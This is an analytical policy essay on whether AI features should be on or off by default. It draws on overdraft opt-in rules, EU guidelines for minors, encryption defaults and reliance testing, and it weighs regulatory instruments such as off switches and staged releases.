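**Turning features off by default withholds their benefits.** The International Center for Law & Economics, an American policy research group, argues in *The Trust Constraint on Personalized AI* that regulators should presume personalised AI is permitted. It cites a finding that workers are 33% more productive in each hour they use generative AI. The paper is about tailoring AI to people's data rather than about defaults, but its argument also applies to defaults, because people who never open the settings menu miss out on a useful feature if it is off by default.

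The best reply is that a company can ask users whether they want a feature on. In the organ donation experiment, almost as many people agreed to donate when they had to choose as when donation was the default, so a company that asks a clear question may keep most of the benefit. The productivity figure also comes from people who use generative AI, and they may gain more from it than people who have it only because it was on by default. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because people can't always judge a feature they have never tried. Many Google users who tried Bing for two weeks liked it better than they had expected.

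**"AI feature" is hard to define.** ICLE argues that AI is "not a single technology", and that one framework for all of it would cover nearly everything people do with software. Mozilla's chief executive, Enzor-DeMeo, is more open to limits on AI but also writes that it has "no agreed-upon definition". Firefox's translation feature and most spam filters depend on machine learning, and few people would want a regulator to turn them off.

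A rule could avoid the problem by describing what a feature does instead of how it works. It could cover software that states medical facts nobody asked for, or that sends messages and deletes files, whether or not anyone calls it AI. A spam filter would get the same assessment and would probably stay on, because missing a scam can do more harm than misplacing a newsletter. ICLE itself recommends targeted privacy standards for AI in law, finance and health care, so it accepts that regulators can single out some uses. People would still disagree about borderline cases, such as when a grammar checker becomes a tool that rewrites people's sentences.

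Repeated approval prompts tire people. Anthropic has argued against rules that would make people approve every action an AI agent takes. In its own study, testers refused fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew.

That evidence is about requests that come dozens of times in a session, whereas a company needs to ask about a default only once. However, someone with 30 apps could face 30 questions, and would probably answer the last few without much thought. A regulator could limit the questions to features that pose serious risks, or let people answer once for a whole device. Leaving a feature off requires no question, as long as the company doesn't keep inviting people to turn it on.

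**The evidence of harm is thin.** ICLE calls worries about filter bubbles and ideological bias "speculative" and expects competition and user feedback to correct many such problems. It concedes that children and less knowledgeable users may absorb information uncritically, but argues that demanding professional customers will push companies to improve their products for everyone. Research on defaults does not rule out this objection, since no published experiment has measured how many more false beliefs people form because an AI feature is on by default.

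But user feedback only works if people notice mistakes, and the companies that could measure how often people miss them don't have to publish the results. Limited evidence is therefore a better argument for making companies test their defaults than for leaving the defaults alone. It is also an argument against immediately banning all default-on features.

### What a default could change: a worked example

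Suppose a million people have access to an AI feature. It produces ten outputs a week for each person who has it on, and 5% of them are wrong. If the feature is on by default, 96% of people keep it on, and they accept 64% of the wrong outputs. If it is off by default, 20% turn it on, and they accept 48% of the wrong outputs.

All of these inputs are assumptions. The 96% is close to the share of Firefox users who turned nothing off, the 64% and 48% come from the meal-planning experiment, and the other figures are invented.

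| Per week | Starts on | Starts off |
|---|---|---|
| People with the feature on | 960,000 | 200,000 |
| Correct outputs | 9,120,000 | 1,900,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 480,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 307,200 | 48,000 |

People accept 6.4 times as many errors when the feature is on by default. Most of the gap comes from reach, since 4.8 times as many people have the feature on (96% ÷ 20%). The rest comes from reliance, since users are 1.33 times as likely to accept each wrong output (64% ÷ 48%). Multiplying 4.8 by 1.33 gives 6.4.

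The reliance factor may be too high, because the 48% in the meal-planning experiment came from designs that slowed people down at every decision, whereas someone who turned on email summaries a month ago now sees them automatically, like everyone else. If people who opt in also accept 64% of errors, they accept 64,000 a week, and the gap shrinks to a factor of 4.8.

The reach factor could also be too high, because people who didn't choose a feature may ignore it. If the 760,000 people who have the feature only because it was on by default read just three of their ten weekly outputs, people would read about 2.1 times as many outputs as under opt-in, not 4.8 times.

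Correct outputs also reach 4.8 times as many people. In the original example, the default adds 7.22 million correct outputs and 259,200 accepted errors a week, or about 28 correct outputs for each accepted error. Having the feature on by default is better overall if an accepted error does, on average, less than about 28 times as much harm as a correct output does good.

If a correct output saves someone ten seconds, 28 of them save just under five minutes. The harm from a misleading newsletter summary will usually be smaller than that benefit, but Dana's missed appointment, which cost €80, far outweighed it. A wrong medicine dose could do harm that no number of saved seconds would make up for, particularly since the person harmed may not be one of those who saved time. The choice of the safer default should therefore depend on how severe the errors are and whether people can undo them.

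Whether a default is reasonable also depends on the model's accuracy. If only 1% of outputs were wrong, a feature that is on by default would still produce 6.4 times as many accepted errors as one that is off by default, but it would add about 145 correct outputs for each extra accepted error. A default that was too risky with last year's model could be reasonable with this year's, so a rule should let companies present new evidence.

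### Can companies undo a default they dislike?

The worked example assumes that most people leave a feature off if it starts off. Willis (2013), in *When Nudges Fail*, argues that they may not if a company wants them to turn it on. Willis calls a default "sticky" if more people stay with it than would otherwise choose it, and "slippery" if fewer stay with it than regulators intended.

The main example is American bank overdrafts. When a card payment took an account below zero, banks often let it through and charged a fee. The median card overdraft was $20, and the average fee was $27. For someone who repaid the money within a week, the fee was equivalent to an annual interest rate of over 7,000%. In one study of banks, about 14% of customers paid more than 90% of all overdraft fees.

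In 2010, new federal rules barred banks from charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and one-off card payments unless the customer had signed up for overdraft coverage. The regulators cited research on pension enrolment and expected most people to stay with the default. To stop banks from evading the rules, they required customers to sign up by a deliberate act after seeing a standard notice, and required banks to offer the same account terms to people who didn't sign up.

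Many customers signed up anyway. Willis warns that sources disagree widely on the numbers, but a federal study of several large banks found that 45% of the heaviest overdraft users had signed up by the end of 2010, and 66% at the banks with the most sign-ups. By 2012, some large banks were signing up more than half of their new customers. Yet in a survey that year, over 75% of people who had recently overdrawn said they would rather have a card payment declined than pay a $35 fee.

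Banks made it easy to sign up and tiresome to refuse. They sent stamped cards with a box to tick, put a sign-up button on cash machines and had staff approach customers in person. Some blocked customers from online banking until they answered. In one survey, almost half of those who signed up did so at least partly to stop the marketing.

Banks also benefited from customers' confusion. Nearly two-thirds of people who signed up said they wanted to avoid bouncing paper cheques, which the new default didn't affect. About 60% wanted to avoid a fee for declined card payments, but there was no such fee. Banks could ask customers to agree before the rule took effect, so they presented signing up as a way to keep an account as it was. In a 2012 survey, over half of those who had paid an overdraft fee in the past year did not believe they had agreed to the coverage.

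Only about 15% of all accounts in the federal study had signed up for overdraft coverage by the end of 2010, so the default held for the rest. But most customers rarely or never overdrew, so the default made little difference to them. The people regulators most wanted to protect were the most likely to give up the protection, partly because banks earned the most from them and aimed their marketing at them.

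Willis concludes that a protective default is likely to fail when a company opposes it, the company has access to its customers, the choice is confusing, and people are unsure what they want. All four conditions could easily apply to an AI assistant. The company wants people to use the assistant and controls the screen where they choose. Many users don't know what it reads or how often it is wrong, and they may not know whether they want one because they have never tried one. If a regulator required the assistant to be off by default, the company could ask users to turn it on every morning until they gave in.

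People can also opt out of a protective default without being pressured. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021), in *Rethinking Nudge*, argue that when the options are hard to understand, some people opt out uninformed. Restricting a company's marketing would not prevent that.

### The Commission's citation

In its guidelines on minors, the European Commission cites a later article by the same author, *Why Not Privacy by Default?* (Willis, 2014), as evidence that users tend not to change default settings, but this is only half of the article's argument. Willis predicts that defaults that allow online tracking will be "too sticky" because companies like them, and that defaults that block it will be "too slippery" because companies don't. Willis describes the belief that any default will stick as an assumption policymakers have borrowed from behavioural economics.

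The citation therefore supports the Commission's worry about leaving children with settings that companies prefer. It gives much less support to the proposed solution of starting children on protective settings that some companies would want them to change.

In its guidelines, the European Commission addresses this problem by asking platforms to present the options neutrally and not to encourage minors to weaken their settings. A minor who weakens a setting should see a warning, be able to limit the change to a single session, and have an easy way to undo it, such as a one-click reset. The platform should also occasionally remind the minor what the change could lead to.

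These measures go further than the overdraft rules, which let banks market the coverage as much as they liked outside the official notice. Willis doubts that even strong rules of this kind can restrain a determined company. The Commission could use the guidelines to test this by collecting data on how many minors turn AI features on and how often platforms had invited them to.

### When opt-in starves a protective feature

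Making a feature opt-in can also weaken protection. Instagram used to offer end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message and keeps even Meta from reading it. The feature was off by default and available only in some regions. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would remove the option on 8 May, saying that "very few people were opting in".

In *Built to fail*, a post for Open Terms Archive, Sifaoui (2026) objects that few people use any feature that is optional and hard to find, so the low figure is weak evidence of how many wanted it. Mozilla's low opt-out figures have the reverse problem. WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, has had the same kind of encryption on by default since 2016, and Sifaoui thinks it would be much harder to remove there.

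Meta may have had other reasons. A US law requiring platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request took effect eleven days after the encryption ended. Without encryption, Meta can also scan messages again. Sifaoui doesn't claim to know whether either reason drove the decision.

Child safety groups argue that encryption hides abuse, and Meta projected that encrypting messages by default could cut its reports to the American clearing house for child abuse cases by about 65%. The same default can protect one group and expose another, so a regulator has to ask who benefits before deciding whether on or off is safer.

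A rule that required all AI features to be off by default could affect useful ones the way that default affected encryption. Few people would go looking for a tool that detects scam messages, and a company could then drop it for lack of users. Safeguards like this should usually be on by default.

### What a rule could contain

Regulators have several instruments to choose from, and they can combine them.

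| Instrument | What it would fix | Main cost | How to check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default-off for listed uses | Severe errors reaching people who never chose the feature | Some people miss help they would have wanted | Open new accounts and inspect the settings |
| Active choice | Features that start without the user knowing | Another question, which people may answer carelessly | Inspect the screen and compare answers under different wordings |
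| Off switch that survives updates | Features that return after people refuse them | Engineering work, and people may miss later improvements | Turn the feature off, install an update and look again |
| Limits on prominence | AI output that pushes sources out of sight | Slower answers for people who want the AI's | Record where AI output appears on a sample of screens |
| Written justification and reliance test | Launches without evidence on accepted errors | Delay, expense and paperwork | Read the file and repeat the test |
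| Staged release with a comparison group | Harms that appear only in everyday use | Some people wait for a useful feature | Audit how the company assigned users and what it measured |

### Default-off and active choice

A list of AI uses that are off by default should be short and based on how severe the errors are and whether people can undo them. It might include medical dosage advice, payments, permanent deletion, and tools that make pictures of other people. For these picture tools, the person shown would have to opt in, because the user's consent alone would not protect that person.

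A general-purpose feature could still be on by default for everything else. Google's software already selects which searches get a summary, so it could omit summaries for dosage questions unless the user had opted in. It would sometimes misclassify searches, and a regulator could test for these errors with a fixed set of questions.

The overdraft case suggests that a default-off rule also has to cover how companies then persuade people to turn the feature on. It could limit how often a company may ask, ban false claims about what people will lose by refusing, and stop companies from withholding unrelated features from those who refuse. Regulators could also require companies to report how many people turned the feature on and how many invitations each had received. If most people agreed only after the tenth invitation, the regulator would have reason to investigate how the company was asking.

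Active choice is less restrictive. Lemken (2021), in *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*, reviewed 61 studies and found that making people choose can reduce both the harm from an unsuitable default and the loss of autonomy. However, it may not change behaviour much. In studies that compared all three arrangements, replacing an unwanted default with an active choice tended to have less effect than then replacing the active choice with a default the designer wanted.

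If that holds for AI, many more people would use a risky feature when asked whether they want it than when it is off by default. The organ donation experiment had the opposite pattern, so a regulator shouldn't assume either pattern. The studies in Lemken's review also covered very different decisions, from food to charitable giving.

A company with a stake in the answer can also influence it. Banks were allowed to require new customers to tick one of two boxes, for or against overdraft coverage. Willis suggests that this may be why new customers signed up more often than existing ones. A rule on active choice should therefore require equally prominent buttons and a plain description of what can go wrong. It should also specify what happens if the user closes the screen without answering, which for a listed use should be that the feature stays off.

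ICLE prefers disclosure and opt-out to rules about design. Disclosure has value, because people can't object to something they don't know about. But Lemken found that defaults work about as well when their designers disclose them, so a notice that an AI feature is on may not change what most people do.

### Off switches and prominence

An off switch that persists through updates is the easiest of these measures to defend, because people who like a feature can keep it and a regulator can test the switch in an afternoon. Enzor-DeMeo suggests that the ability to turn AI off may be the most important AI feature.

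A switch that turns off all AI features has to cover new features as well as existing ones. Someone who has turned off all AI in an email program shouldn't later find a new assistant there because the company gave it a separate setting. People also need a switch for each feature, so that they can turn off summaries without losing translation.

A single browser or phone setting for AI features could save people from repeating their choice in every product. ICLE describes two attempts at this for online tracking. Do Not Track, a browser setting, failed partly because websites had no legal duty to respect it. Global Privacy Control has worked better because California law recognises it as a valid way to opt out. Legislators could give a setting for AI features similar legal force, though they would first have to agree on what it covers.

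None of this helps people who don't know the feature is there. The Firefox figures suggest that few people use even a well-publicised switch, for whatever reason. A notice containing the switch, shown when a feature first appears, would reach more people than a settings page.

Limits on prominence are harder to write. A rule that AI summaries must appear below the third search result might work on a large monitor but push them off the first screen on a phone. Regulators would also be designing a product on which many companies compete, and people who want a quick answer would have to scroll for it. Most of the evidence that position matters is about clicks rather than false beliefs.

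A narrower rule would be easier to justify. For listed uses, a company could offer the summary through a button and place the original source next to each of its claims. The regulator could then compare how many people open the source and how many leave with a wrong answer.

### Testing before and after launch

The company would explain in writing why a feature should be on by default, estimate how many people would choose it if asked, and identify which errors would do the most harm and how people could undo them. The reliance test would measure underreliance as well as overreliance, so that a company couldn't pass by making its feature so annoying that people ignored it.

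The test does not need to be large. If 385 people each judged one output with a planted error, the company could estimate the acceptance rate to within about five percentage points. Testing several groups separately, such as older users or people reading in a second language, would take several times as many people. That is a small expense for a company with millions of users but could be a burden for a start-up, so regulators might limit the duty to large services.

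The main danger of requiring companies to test defaults before launch is that the tests become a formality. A company could choose easy questions or test unusually careful people. Regulators could reduce this risk by choosing some of the questions themselves, occasionally repeating a test with their own participants, and comparing the company's predictions with what happened after the launch.

To make that comparison, they would need a staged release that turns the feature on for some people at random and leaves it off for others, like the experiment Mozilla could run on Firefox. The company would also record complaints, corrected errors and harm. The regulator would see the data before the feature reached everyone, and could ask independent researchers to check the analysis.

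This would address the complaint that the evidence on defaults is thin. Companies that already test new designs on random groups of users would have much of what they need to do it. It would delay a useful feature for some people, but usually only by weeks or months. If a feature affects people outside the group that has it, as Meta's image tool did, the comparison would miss part of the harm unless the company also followed those people.

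A staged release is also poor at detecting rare harms. Suppose that each year a feature seriously harms one in 10,000 of the people who have it. In a group of 100,000, about ten people would be harmed in a year, and probably only one in the first month. The company might see nothing unusual and give the feature to everyone. For severe errors, it would need to run tests with planted mistakes before the launch and keep a comparison group for much longer afterwards.

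### Matching the instrument to the risk

For a low-stakes feature such as newsletter summaries, a clear notice and an off switch that stays off are probably enough. Dosage advice is better off by default, with limits on how the company may invite people to turn it on. For features in between, a large company could turn them on by default if its tests supported doing so, and regulators could require it to have users choose if they didn't. A company could also ask regulators to remove a use from the list of those that must be off by default as its model improved.

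The EU could split such a rule across different laws. The European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act* page lists a proposal for the fourth quarter of 2026. Limits on repeated invitations and hidden off switches would fit in that act. The reliance test and staged release would fit better in the risk assessments that the Digital Services Act already requires from the largest platforms and search engines. Features built into phones and word processors would mostly fall outside those assessments, so legislators would have to decide whether to cover them separately.
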